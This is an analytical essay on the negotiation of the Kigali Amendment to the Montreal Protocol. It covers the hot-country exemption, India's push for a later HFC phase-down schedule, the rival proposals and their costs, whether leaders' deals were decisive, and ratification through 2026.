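On the last full day in Dubai, a group of developing countries proposed text for an exemption for countries with very high temperatures, wherever a type of equipment had no suitable substitute. It would last five years, and a country could renew it for another five if the treaty's technical panel found that substitutes were still lacking. The sponsors also wanted the treaty's compliance committee to defer action against exempt countries that exceeded their HCFC limits. Developed countries asked how hot a country had to be, which equipment would qualify and who could end the exemption. Defining very high temperatures was difficult because the technical panel had told the same meeting that no universal definition existed.

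The parties agreed on the exemption in principle, including a definition, when the working group met in Geneva in April 2016. They developed the terms in Vienna that July, and at Kigali the lawyers only had to turn them into treaty language. A country qualifies if, over ten consecutive years, it averages at least two months a year with a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C. It must notify the secretariat at least a year before its HFC freeze begins. The exemption lasts four years from the freeze and applies only to listed types of equipment. The technical panel reviews the list every four years, and the parties can extend the exemption.

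The sponsors got a shorter first period than they had asked for, but they avoided the limit of a single renewal. They got the compliance deferral for 2025 and 2026, for HCFC-22 in the listed equipment, with the possibility of more. But the Fund does not pay to replace gases while a country is exempting them, so an exempt country has a financial reason to give up the exemption once substitutes are available.

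The exemption was a well-aimed concession because it met the Gulf states' oldest technical objection without excusing any country from the phase-down as a whole. Nobody knew how much it would harm the climate, since the technical panel told delegates at Kigali that it had not calculated this. The exemption alone did not satisfy the Gulf states, which also obtained a later schedule.

### Vienna, July 2016

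The Geneva session in April had to stop before the parties had worked through the mandate. IISD reports that an informal group had suggested solutions on funding and flexibility, but patents and other financing questions needed more time. The parties held three consecutive meetings in Vienna from 15 to 23 July. At the first, they resumed the April session and completed the list of challenges. They began to negotiate over the four proposals only at the second, a new session of the working group. At the third, an extraordinary Meeting of the Parties, ministers discussed how to finish the negotiations that year, and the parties asked the technical panel to compare the climate benefits and costs of the rival schedules.

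This order mattered because the mandate required solutions before proposals. Once the parties had recorded the solutions, a sceptical government could no longer point to the list as a reason to wait. According to Down To Earth, several parties instead strongly opposed discussing the proposals in Vienna because they felt that the consolidated draft left issues out. The developed countries then offered dates, and others answered with theirs. The magazine also complains that observers could not attend many of the informal meetings, including talks on funding and dates. The public record therefore shows more clearly when the parties reached each stage than who gave way.

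### How African and Gulf governments moved

African governments were divided at MOP 25, where Libya opposed the contact group that the African Group had requested. In Paris in July 2015, Togo wanted to postpone the proposals, but Senegal and Kenya pressed for a combined text. A year later, the African Group, the Pacific islands and the European Union all supported the earliest freeze date on offer for developing countries.

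Rwanda's government then hosted the final meeting, and its environment minister, Vincent Biruta, presided. President Paul Kagame urged delegates to do the job well, not merely to "get an amendment done." Rwanda and Morocco also drafted a decision on energy efficiency, an issue on which the Gulf states had often asked for more work. Saudi Arabia and Qatar supported the decision in the closing session, and Bahrain withdrew a request to postpone it. The African and island states accepted later baseline years than they wanted, partly to keep the number of groups among developing countries to two.

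The Gulf states changed later and for narrower reasons. Five of them had opposed a contact group in 2013, and all but the United Arab Emirates were trying to hold back the proposals in July 2015. The Emirates hosted MOP 27 that November, and its environment minister, Rashid Ahmed Bin Fahad, told the meeting to move beyond discussing challenges and find solutions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some long-time sceptics expressed "sudden support" for negotiations as the exemption text appeared. It does not name them, but the link to the exemption suggests that Gulf states were among them. By July 2016 the Gulf states had proposed dates for their own freeze. At Kigali, the delegate from Kuwait, which had wanted the subject off the agenda three years earlier, presented a joint proposal on baselines for all the developing countries.

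### Could the process have started without China and India?

Those who credit the leaders' deals can make a strong case that, under consensus, none of these forums could open while China and India refused. On this view, the negotiators had work to do only because presidents and prime ministers had given it to them. A report by the Taiwan government gives this some support. It attributes the agreement on a contact group to coordination by several major countries, but does not name them.

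The reply is overstated for the early years, because contact groups and an informal group had discussed HFCs before Sunnylands. But the reply is right that none of these groups negotiated an amendment text. India had submitted its own proposal before the Bangkok workshop opened, so the workshop cannot have changed India's mind about the treaty. Modi's government made the decision, and the meetings gave it a place to bargain.

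China's case is less clear. Its delegates opposed a contact group just after Xi had endorsed one, and two years later a Chinese official was helping to lead one. The meeting records do not show a workshop or a fellow delegate persuading China to change. For China, the third explanation rests only on the fact that by 2015 the talks dealt with the money and flexibility its delegates had been asking for.

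Other governments kept refusing after China and India had stopped. Seven months passed between India's proposal and the creation of the contact group, and in July 2015 the governments holding back the talks were mainly Gulf states, Pakistan and a few others in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Most of them had signed no leaders' statement on HFCs, though Saudi Arabia and Indonesia had endorsed the G20 paragraph. They gave way in the treaty's own meetings, in return for the order of work in the mandate, the promises on funding and the exemption. The Protocol allows parties to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, so the amendment's supporters could in theory have outvoted them. But the supporters kept to consensus, so they had to satisfy even the single holdout in Dubai.

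The negotiators also needed help from their capitals at the end. More than 40 ministers came to Kigali, including John Kerry, and with their ministers there, delegates could no longer stall by asking for time to consult. The most persistent sponsors included the United States, which submitted its proposal year after year alongside a small state, Micronesia. India's proposal arrived in April 2015 and joined these two at a session that the parties had scheduled five months earlier.

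## How India obtained a later schedule

India submitted its proposal on 16 April 2015, just before the treaty's spring meeting in Bangkok, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's notice *India submits amendment proposal to the Montreal Protocol*. The government now accepted a phase-down under the treaty but wanted developing countries to start about ten years later than the other sponsors proposed. The parties took 18 months to settle the dates.

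### India's opening terms

India wanted developing countries to calculate their baselines from average HFC use in 2028 to 2030. They would freeze their use in 2031 and cut it to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2050, with the steps in between to be agreed later. Developed countries would freeze in 2016 and reach 15 per cent by 2035, the trade news site Cooling Post reported. India called the 15 years between the two freezes a "grace period", during which substitutes would become safe, affordable and widely available.

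The late baseline mattered as much as the late freeze. Where HFC use is growing, each year's delay in the baseline raises the average, and therefore the country's permanent limit. The delay also gives companies a reason to use more HFCs during the baseline years. The treaty's technical panel told delegates in 2016 that it had not considered this risk, according to UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016).

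India also asked for more money than the Multilateral Fund normally pays. It wanted the full cost of converting its factories and compensation for profits lost when HFC plants closed, according to Carbon Pulse's *India in HFC talks U-turn but “asking for a lot”, say experts*. Down To Earth adds that the full cost was to include patents, technology transfer and research. According to NRDC's *Progress on Climate Change*, the parties still had to settle whether the Fund would pay full costs or just the extra costs it usually covers. One expert told Carbon Pulse that the proposal was "a huge step forward" because India had previously refused to negotiate, but also saw problems in it.

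### The rival dates in Vienna

In July 2016, with the Vienna talks deadlocked, developed countries proposed new dates. According to Down To Earth, India, China and Middle Eastern governments objected that these dates put most of the burden on developing countries. The magazine also published the competing dates for developing countries.

| Proposed by | Baseline years for HFCs | Freeze year |
|---|---|---|
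| African Group, Pacific islands, a group of Latin American countries, European Union, United States and other developed countries | 2017–2019 | 2021 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba, English-speaking Caribbean | 2021–2023 | 2025 |
| China, Pakistan | 2019–2025 | 2025–2026 |
| Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–2027 | 2029 |
| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 |

India had repeated its 2015 dates, as the Shakti Foundation notes, and its proposed freeze was two years later than any other proposal. More than 100 countries preferred a 2021 freeze, according to Firstpost's *India should take lead in amending Montreal Protocol*. The parties eventually gave India the dates that the Gulf states had proposed.

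Most developed countries proposed for themselves a baseline of 2011 to 2013 and a first cut of 10 per cent in 2019. Russia and Belarus wanted to begin in 2020 with a limit equal to their full baseline.

### What each proposal would save and cost

The technical panel presented its comparison of the four formal proposals on 10 October, the first day of MOP 28 in Kigali. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives the panel's estimates for the developing countries' schedules.

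| Proposal | Emissions avoided by 2050 (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Cost to the Multilateral Fund |
|---|---|---|
| North American | 75,850 | $3.4–5.3 billion |
| Island states | 74,890 | $4.6–7.0 billion |
| European Union | 53,260 | $5.6–8.5 billion |
| India | 26,130 | $9.3–14.2 billion |

On these figures, the Fund would have paid roughly eight times as much for each tonne avoided under India's schedule as under the North American one. Delay raises the cost because companies keep building factories and selling equipment that use HFCs. The Fund then has more factories to convert, and the equipment needs servicing for years. The proposals differed far less for developed countries, where the estimated savings ranged from 10,000 to 12,470 million tonnes.

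The gap between India's schedule and the others was probably smaller than it appears in the table. The panel assumed that developing countries would make no cuts under India's plan until just before 2050, although India intended the parties to agree on interim steps. Canada's delegate pointed out that such steps would raise the savings. The European Union made the same complaint about the panel's treatment of its proposal. Even so, interim cuts would have started from a baseline eleven years later than the one the African and island states wanted.

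The cost figures also cover only factory conversions, plant closures and servicing, leaving out project preparation and training. A recent report from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research body in Austria, put the costs much higher, but the panel had not had time to study it. Saudi Arabia, supported by Argentina, Egypt and others, wanted an estimate of every conversion cost. The panel's result contradicts the 2016 Indian study that found an early freeze far more expensive than a late one. The two probably measured different costs, since a country can save money by waiting for cheaper coolants even if the Fund eventually pays more.

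### Money for early movers

The donors tried to make early dates more attractive. On 22 September 2016, the US government hosted a meeting in New York at which more than 100 delegates called for an "early freeze date" (Gale 2016, *Keeping up Momentum on HFC reduction*). *100 countries push phase out potentially disastrous greenhouse gas* (Milman 2016) reported that leaders there also pledged money for developing countries. UNEP puts the pledge at $80 million from governments and philanthropists, for early action and energy efficiency if the parties adopted an ambitious amendment. Norway later offered extra money for 2017 if developing countries accepted a sufficiently early freeze.

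The pledge could help a small country start early, but it was less than 2.5 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate of the Fund's costs. It was unlikely to persuade Indian officials, who wanted a guarantee that lasted as long as India's obligations. Five days after the New York meeting, R. R. Rashmi, a senior environment ministry official, argued that the donors' commitment "has to be absolute", according to Firstpost.

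### India's offer and its case against China

India made its most important concession before MOP 28 opened. At informal talks in Kigali, where the working group resumed on 8 October, India offered to bring its baseline forward to 2024–2026 and to cut HFC use by 10 per cent by 2032. In return, developed countries would have to cut their use by 70 per cent by 2027, three years earlier than they had planned, and provide more money and technology. Down To Earth reports that developed countries had not accepted these terms, and an Indian official told Business Standard that there was "no change in their position".

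India also wanted China to move first. A 2014 industry study cited in Down To Earth put yearly HFC use at about 470 grams per person in developed countries, 117 grams in China and 17 grams in India, with an average of about 40 grams for developing countries. Indian delegates also complained that the Multilateral Fund had helped pay for Chinese factories that exported to developed countries. A CEEW research brief cites projections that China would produce 31 per cent of the world's HFC emissions in 2050 and India 7 per cent.

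These figures are a good reason to give China and India different dates, but they don't explain which countries joined India on the later schedule. Wealthy Gulf states received it, while African and island states asked for an earlier schedule than China did. The two groups reflect what governments would accept more than how much each had contributed to the problem.

### The bargaining at Kigali

On Tuesday 11 October, Kuwait's delegate proposed two baselines on behalf of all developing countries, one averaging 2020 to 2022 and the other 2024 to 2026. China's delegate explained that each country could choose either one. Brazil's delegate said the group was still negotiating the freeze years, so the developed countries had to judge an incomplete offer. Canada objected that it could not estimate the climate benefit without knowing which countries would choose which baseline.

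Down To Earth reports that developed countries led by the United States opposed the double baseline. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a milder reaction that day, in which the United States and Switzerland asked for details and the European Union was willing to consider the idea. Most of the opposition may have come in private. Canada's question was reasonable, because the climate benefit depended heavily on whether China took the earlier dates.

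On Thursday ministers discussed the remaining issues in public. India's environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, said his country produced only about 2 per cent of HFC emissions and named seven unresolved problems, including patents, economic growth and the cost of substitutes. Gina McCarthy, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, replied that governments should ask whether an amendment would leave them better off on each point.

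India announced the same day that its companies must stop releasing HFC-23, the waste gas from making HCFC-22. Down To Earth presents this as a moral victory that put pressure on the United States and China, which agreed to control the gas by 2020. The pressure on Washington was probably slight, because the North American proposal already included controls on by-product emissions, according to EPA's *Benefits of Addressing HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016). But India had acted before the treaty required it to, which made it harder to accuse the government of merely seeking delay.

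By Thursday night many delegates had lost hope of an agreement because the contact group had adjourned before discussing the hardest issues. Senior officials and ministers held bilateral meetings on Friday morning, and that evening an informal group put together the final package. Down To Earth attributes the deal to a meeting between Dave and John Kerry on the last day. It reports that India agreed there to the 2024–2026 baseline and an 85 per cent cut by 2047, in return for faster cuts by developed countries.

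The timing fits the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of Friday, but the Bulletin doesn't list who attended the bilateral meetings. The magazine also gets China's baseline years wrong in the same passage, so its account of a private conversation needs some caution. Kerry may well have closed the deal with Dave, but he did not obtain the earlier baseline there, because India had offered it almost a week before. In his speech to the meeting, Kerry publicly accepted the principle India wanted, telling delegates that an amendment would recognise countries' differences through separate baselines and schedules.

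### The package adopted on 15 October

The parties went through the draft overnight and adopted it at 6:54 on Saturday morning. Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf states: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. All other developing countries are in Group 1.

| | Most developed countries | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
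| Allowance added, as a share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Later cuts, measured from the baseline | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also received easier terms than other developed countries, with a larger HCFC allowance and a first cut of only 5 per cent, in 2020.

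India accepted a freeze and a final limit three years earlier than it had proposed, and a baseline four years earlier. It also accepted fixed interim cuts. India had asked developed countries to bring their 70 per cent cut forward by three years from 2030, and they moved it by one, to 2029. Down To Earth's *MOP 28* reports that they kept an HCFC allowance in their baselines, although developing countries had wanted it removed. China accepted a freeze one or two years earlier than it had proposed in Vienna, while the African and island states accepted a freeze three years later than they wanted. Pakistan did unusually well, since it had proposed the same dates as China in Vienna but got a freeze four years after China's.

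Developed countries conceded more on money than on dates. They promised "sufficient additional financial resources" and agreed that lost profits, compensation for displaced workers and research would be eligible for payment. Patents and royalties qualify when they are "necessary and cost-effective". India got much of what it had asked for in 2015, but the parties named no total. For new equipment and operations, the Fund still pays only the extra cost. India's delegate also warned against treating the two groups differently on finance.

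Some countries expected to fund this promise did not accept that they had to pay. Russia, speaking for its group of five countries, proposed making all contributions for HFC work voluntary. The European Union refused because many developing countries had accepted an amendment only on the assurance of new money. Russia's group withdrew the proposal but put on record that it would regard its own payments as voluntary.

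Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia objected to the 2024 freeze and wanted it moved to 2025. Indonesia's government had chosen that year after consulting its industry, and Thailand's delegate feared that Thai companies would not be ready. The European Union answered that the HCFC allowance would help them comply. All three governments let the amendment pass, and Indonesia's delegate had said that her country would not block consensus. They obtained a note in the meeting report, but their freeze stayed at 2024.

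### A worked illustration

For example, an invented country might use 100 units of HFCs in 2021, with use growing by 10 per cent a year. Its cap is its average HFC use over the three baseline years plus an HCFC allowance worth 65 units. On the Group 1 track, the baseline years are 2020 to 2022, when its use averages about 100 units, so its cap is about 165. The table compares this with its caps on the Group 2 track and on India's opening dates, assuming the same allowance throughout.

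| | Group 1 | Group 2 | India's opening dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average HFC use in the baseline years | 100 | 147 | 215 |
| Cap during the freeze | 165 | 212 | 280 |
| First year in which growth would exceed the cap | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Limit in 2040 | 83 | 169 | Not fixed |
| Limit from 2047 | 33 | 32 | Not fixed until 2050, then 42 |

In this example, Group 2's freeze comes four years later but delays the first real constraint by only two years, because the Group 1 cap leaves room for growth until 2027. The country gains more from Group 2's higher cap and the slow cuts that follow. In 2040 it is allowed to use twice as much HFC in Group 2 as in Group 1. If its use grew until it reached the cap and then stayed at the legal limit, it would use about 44 per cent more HFCs from 2024 to 2050 in Group 2 than in Group 1.

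The two tracks end at almost the same level, but the Group 2 limit falls from 148 to 32 in a single step in 2047. A government that waited for the deadline would have to cut more than three quarters of its remaining HFC use at once.

### What the delay bought

The later dates let Indian companies buy substitutes after other countries have made them cheaper. India had argued at Kigali that developing countries should start when developed countries' use fell to 30 per cent of their baseline, because companies would by then be making substitutes in large volumes. Developed countries reach that point in 2029, three years before India's first cut. IGSD (2016) expected early action in developed countries to make substitutes cheaper for developing countries in general, so India's extra years add to an advantage that Group 1 already has.

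India also expected to avoid some patent costs. Down To Earth reports that the patents on using HFOs as coolants expire in India in 2026 or 2028, and that the government chose its baseline to match. Companies that convert after expiry would not need a licence. This could explain why India refused to freeze before 2028, but it is a less convincing account of how the government chose the dates, since India had first asked for 2031 and the Gulf states had already proposed 2028 in Vienna. Patents also mattered less to companies that could use propane and other hydrocarbons. The magazine put the extra cost of small hydrocarbon air conditioners at 5 to 8 per cent.

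Group 2 also has a later cut-off for conversion funding. Its companies can seek money to convert HFC capacity built before 1 January 2024, whereas the cut-off for Group 1 is 1 January 2020. Indian manufacturers could therefore keep expanding for four more years and still ask the Fund to pay for converting the new plants. This helps a growing industry but weakens the incentive to skip HFCs altogether.

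The parties also instructed the technical panel to carry out a review four or five years before 2028 and consider giving Group 2 two more years to comply with its freeze if demand in some sectors had grown beyond a set threshold.

### Whether a smaller concession would have been enough

Indian reactions were favourable. *A win-win deal*, in Down To Earth, quotes India's environment ministry describing the schedule as "realistic and viable" for a fast-growing economy. Sunita Narain, who heads the Centre for Science and Environment, welcomed the larger responsibility it placed on China. Her deputy, Chandra Bhushan, calculated that the agreement doubled the climate benefit of India's original proposal. This is consistent with the magazine's estimate that the agreement would avoid about 70 billion tonnes, against roughly 36 billion in the panel's figures for India's plan with developed countries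 included. But almost no other government supported India's proposal, so it is a low standard for judging the agreement.

The donors had reason to want less delay, because delay would make them pay more for a smaller benefit. The US delegation stressed the panel's finding that early dates would cost the least and save the most, and the European Union warned that starting five years later would double the yearly climate impact of HFCs by 2030. Some campaigners put part of the responsibility on the donors. *The Importance of Ambition in the 2016 HFC Phase-Down Agreement* argued that developed countries should match or exceed what they asked of others, and noted that the European Union's own rules were already stricter than any of the proposals. Developed countries could have offered the 70 per cent cut by 2027 that India wanted from them, and asked India for an earlier freeze in exchange.

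India probably would not have accepted an earlier schedule. It had already moved three years, and the Gulf states wanted the same dates for their own reasons, so the developed countries would have had to persuade a whole group of governments. Pressure did bring China's freeze forward by a year or two, and Indonesia yielded on its date. But Indonesia had made clear that it would not block an agreement, and India gave no such assurance. Consensus therefore probably required terms close to the 2024–2026 baseline and the 2028 freeze.

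The slow cuts after 2032 are harder to defend. Reports of India's October offer give a date for only one cut, 10 per cent by 2032, which the parties adopted unchanged. Nothing in those reports suggests that India would have refused an agreement that took Group 2 below 70 per cent of its baseline before 2047. The negotiators settled the schedules as a package in private, so India or the Gulf states may also have insisted on the slow later cuts. If they did not, the developed countries could have conceded the same freeze date and still obtained deeper cuts in the 2040s.

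The later schedule does limited harm to the climate because China, the world's largest HFC producer, is in Group 1. If the later schedule had applied to every developing country, as India proposed in 2015, it would have covered China too. The parties can also bring the dates forward by adjustment, as they did repeatedly for earlier chemicals, but in practice they decide by consensus, so India and the Gulf states would have to agree.

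## Were the leaders' deals necessary, sufficient or only helpful?

Most of the terms the parties adopted at Kigali, including the schedules, the exemption for hot countries and the rules on funding, are not in the leaders' statements of 2013. The negotiators worked them out later, but they may not have been able to begin until the presidents had spoken. The three explanations lead to different expectations on this and several other points.

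| | If leaders decided | If industry and domestic politics decided | If the treaty's negotiators decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When governments changed position | Soon after a summit | When companies were ready or a new government took office | During treaty meetings, in return for concessions | China at Sunnylands in 2013; India in 2014, under a new prime minister; the Gulf states in 2015 and 2016, as the exemption took shape |
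| MOP 25, October 2013 | Opponents give way | Countries whose producers sell at home keep resisting | Informal talks continue | India and China both oppose a contact group; a discussion group meets |
| Freeze years | The leaders' choice | The producers' choice | A compromise between proposals | China freezes earlier than most of its producers wanted; India freezes three years earlier than it had proposed |
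| After the leaders left office | Support fades | Support lasts while companies profit | Support lasts while the Fund and the meetings work | The United States ratifies under Biden and stays in under Trump, with looser domestic rules |

The leaders' deals best explain the timing of China's change in position. A new government best explains India's change, and concessions in the talks best explain the Gulf states' shift. The parties decided by consensus, so the amendment needed the agreement of all these governments.

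### What the 2013 deals left undone

The deals would have been sufficient if they had guaranteed an amendment. At MOP 25, four months after Sunnylands, India tried to take the amendments off the agenda and China opposed a contact group. The parties then bargained for three more years. Durwood Zaelke of IGSD had called the phase-down "all but inevitable" after Sunnylands, and the forty-month delay does not in itself prove him wrong, because an inevitable agreement can still take years to negotiate.

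The stronger objection is that the talks could have failed at several points in those months. Indian voters could have returned a government as divided as Singh's. A single country nearly blocked the decision in Dubai, and at Kigali many delegates had lost hope before the last day. Nothing in the 2013 statements would have resolved these difficulties. Negotiators had to find further concessions each time, and India first needed a prime minister who could overrule his ministries.

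The parties also had less time than they knew. Obama left office 14 weeks after the Kigali meeting, and his successor, Donald Trump, had promised to abandon the Paris climate agreement. If the parties had delayed their decision by a year, American companies would still have wanted an amendment, so one might have passed eventually. But the United States would probably have stopped pressing other governments for early freeze dates.

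### Whether China would have moved anyway

China's consent was close to a precondition. The amendment's supporters could in theory have outvoted China, but the parties have avoided voting throughout the treaty's history. In July 2026 they were still trying to fill seats on the committee that reviews compliance, and the treaty's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, hoped to avoid a vote, which would have been the first under the Protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). In 2015 the supporters would have had to break with this practice to overrule China, and China, the largest producer, could then have declined to ratify.

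It is harder to tell whether China's consent required a deal between presidents. The best evidence would be a Chinese government document from before April 2013, when John Kerry raised HFCs in Beijing, but no such document is public. It would suggest that Sunnylands merely announced existing policy if it showed that the planning agency had already decided to accept controls under the Protocol, and that the summit was decisive if the ministries meant to keep refusing. The available evidence, including Hart's account of tightening policy and the companies' investments, suggests that China was going to accept controls at some point, but does not indicate when.

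Yang accepts that American and European persuasion may have helped but argues that it cannot explain why China moved faster and further than India, since the United States held bilateral talks with both. This is a fair objection to any account based on diplomacy alone, but the United States treated the two countries differently. American officials spent about two months preparing an agreement with China that suited both sides, whereas in 2013 they gave India mostly warnings and a request to sign.

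Yang asks why China's political system, if it made bold commitments possible, had not produced any earlier. The same objection applies to Yang's own explanation, China's reliance on exports, because Chinese companies were already exporting in 2010. The loss of the carbon credits and the new European rules are better candidates because those changes happened between 2010 and 2013.

China's leadership had also changed. Xi became head of the Communist Party in November 2012 and president in March 2013, three months before Sunnylands. He may have changed the policy himself, as Modi later did in India, and used the joint statement to announce it. This is hard to separate from the effect of diplomacy, because a new leader who wants a successful first summit has a reason to offer something.

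Another argument that the deals were necessary is that a joint deal removes each side's excuse for not acting. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), a US research group, noted in *The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* (2016) that the United States and China had each cited the other's inaction for years. That was true of climate policy in general, but the argument applies less well to HFCs. The United States had been proposing controls on them since 2009, so China could hardly complain of American inaction.

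China would probably have accepted controls on HFCs within a few years without Sunnylands, because the European Union adopted its own phase-down in 2014 and Chinese exporters would have faced more pressure every year. But it might well have done so too late for a 2016 agreement, and perhaps with a freeze date closer to the 2027 to 2029 that much of its industry preferred. The leaders' deals are therefore more likely to have affected the amendment's date and terms than to have been necessary for it.

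It is also unclear how much the leaders' deals helped to open the contact group. The parties could not have set one up in 2015 against China's wishes. Xi had endorsed one in September 2013, but his delegates still opposed it six weeks later. They may not have received new instructions, or they may have been told to hold out for money. Their instructions for October 2013 and for 2015 would show which. If they were holding out for money, the promises in the Dubai mandate did more to open the group than the presidents' agreement did.

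### Whether the deal with China brought in India

India waited 15 months after China gave way, and held out for later dates. If isolation had caused India to change its position, as campaigners expected, it should have given way soon after China and on similar terms.

Fear of Chinese competition is a better explanation, but it probably influenced officials rather than companies, since India's largest producer was still expanding its HFC output in 2014. Modi also had a personal reason to seek good relations with Washington, which had denied him a visa in 2005. He first agreed to use the Montreal Protocol's institutions during his first visit to the United States as prime minister.

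The papers behind the Modi government's decision, from May to September 2014, would help to separate these motives. If officials were worried about Chinese contracts or Chinese access to the Multilateral Fund, Sunnylands contributed to India's change. If they wrote mainly about American investment and the coming visit, India might have made the same deal whatever China had done. India and China generally keep government records closed for 25 years, so the files from 2013 and 2014 are unlikely to be released before the late 2030s. Until then, a candid memoir by Xie Zhenhua, or by an official who advised Singh or Modi, would add more than further American accounts, because the uncertainty is about decisions made in Beijing and Delhi.

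### Why small groups agree more easily

Political scientists call bargaining among a few key states, instead of all of them, "minilateralism." Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, examines three arguments for it. A few governments can bargain more efficiently than nearly two hundred. They can form a club with benefits reserved for members, which discourages countries from leaving the effort to others. And a forum that gives the major powers a special place may make them more willing to support the wider regime. But Falkner doubts that clubs can overcome the structural barriers to an ambitious global climate agreement.

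Sunnylands was a club of two, and its only advantage was that a small group can bargain more easily. The presidents stated a shared aim, which is easy to do and can raise expectations, but they created no benefit for members and no penalty for countries that stayed out. The Montreal Protocol had both. Developing countries can draw on its Fund, and the Kigali Amendment bars parties from trading HFCs with non-parties from 2033. Governments outside the presidents' agreement therefore had reasons to join the amendment.

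Another theory concerns the smallest set of states that would gain by cooperating even if everyone else did nothing. The political scientist Duncan Snidal developed this idea of a "k-group", and Milkoreit uses it in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* to study the American role in the Paris talks. For HFCs the k-group was probably tiny, because much of the world's production was in China and much of its use was in the United States. In principle the two could have limited much of the world's HFC use by themselves. They chose to work through the treaty, probably because neither wanted its companies to lose business to firms in countries without limits.

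Small groups have trouble with legitimacy because the governments they leave out may reject the result. This happened at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, where the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the Copenhagen Accord among themselves. Many other delegations objected to both its content and the way it was made. Yet *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* points out that the Paris Agreement, which almost every government welcomed in 2015, closely resembles the accord. Copenhagen is strong evidence that leaders' deals are not sufficient, because China, India and the United States all backed the text and the conference still did not adopt it. The Kigali negotiators avoided the same outcome partly because the excluded governments had three years to change the terms.

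### Three other agreements

The Montreal Protocol began without China or India. Governments adopted it in 1987 and set up its Fund in London in 1990. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both used few CFCs at the time but expected to use many more as their citizens bought refrigerators, so the parties designed terms to attract them. The treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply and restricted trade with non-parties. The parties also agreed to increase the Fund from $160 million to as much as $240 million as more countries joined, chiefly with China and India in mind. This history weakens the claim that a deal with every future great power must come before a treaty. But the United States and the European Community, which then dominated CFC production, had to settle their differences. The Protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption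 had ratified it. The 1987 case therefore supports the narrower claim that the countries currently making most of a product must agree to limit it.

Before the Paris conference, Obama and Xi announced their national climate targets together in November 2014. Their officials had prepared the announcement for more than a year, on American initiative. It gave the talks momentum and put pressure on India, and the presidents' wording on countries' responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances" reappeared in the Paris Agreement. Much as in Bangkok, China's negotiators then returned to the defensive positions of a bloc of developing countries that included India and Saudi Arabia, at the next UN conference, in Lima that December. The parties had already agreed in Warsaw in 2013 on the main design of the Paris Agreement, under which each government sets its own target. Scholars have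 offered many other reasons for the success at Paris. Allan and Roger's *Making the Paris Agreement* lists civil society, leadership, learning and careful management of the talks alongside great-power politics. The case shows that a leaders' deal sped up a negotiation whose form was largely settled, but not that the talks would have failed without it.

In September 2015 Obama and Xi made a political pledge that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The G20 leaders endorsed the same principle in November, much as the G20 had adopted the Sunnylands wording on HFCs within three months in 2013. But no treaty followed, and by late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking its promise. Governments had no existing treaty body, with yearly meetings and a fund, that could take up the subject. Compliance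 was also much harder to check, because hackers hide their work and governments deny employing them, while a chemical plant's output can be counted. This is a second case, after Copenhagen, in which great powers agreed but no treaty resulted. It suggests that HFC diplomacy succeeded partly because a suitable treaty system already existed.

### Ratification by the three powers

China, India and the United States all took more than four years to ratify the Kigali Amendment.

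| | Ratified | Time after adoption | Leader at adoption | Leader at ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | June 2021 | 4 years 8 months | Xi Jinping | Xi Jinping |
| India | September 2021 | 4 years 11 months | Narendra Modi | Narendra Modi |
| United States | October 2022 | 6 years | Barack Obama | Joe Biden |

The amendment needed only 20 ratifications, and smaller and middle-sized states brought it into force in January 2019 without the United States, China or India. It covered little of the world's HFC production until China joined. Xi announced China's decision to join in April 2021, in a call with the leaders of France and Germany. The United States had not yet ratified, so by then China was evidently not making its own participation conditional on American ratification. Trump did not send the amendment to the Senate during his first term. Biden did, and 21 Republicans joined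 the Democrats in approving it 69 to 27.

Other developed countries were also slow. CEEW counted only 18 ratifications among about 50 developed parties by January 2019, when their first cut was due, and found that developed countries' HFC emissions had risen by 4.8 per cent since the Kigali meeting. It also accused the United States of proposing an inflated baseline in 2021. The production baseline was 375 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 157 million tonnes above reported US production in 2019. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the baseline comes from earlier years and includes an HCFC allowance. Even so, the early limits were easy to accept, because a 40 per cent cut from that baseline, due in 2024, would still have allowed slightly more production than in 2019.

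By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. China, India and the United States remained parties to it. But a concession that secured a government's consent to the text did not always secure its ratification. Of the ten countries that obtained the later schedule, Iran, Iraq and Qatar had not joined, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan joined only in 2025, according to IIR's *Looking back on 2025*.

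### American participation in 2026

The Trump administration has loosened domestic HFC rules without leaving the amendment. In May 2026 Trump announced that he was ending what he called his predecessor's "ridiculous" regulations on refrigerators and air conditioners, according to Japan Today's *Trump eases 'ridiculous' curbs on greenhouse gases used in refrigerants* (2026). An earlier Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule restricted the coolants companies could put in new equipment, and would have limited those in new supermarket systems to 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The new rule raises that limit to 1,400 times until 2032, when the stricter limits return, and gives some equipment for making computer chips until 2030 to comply, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026).

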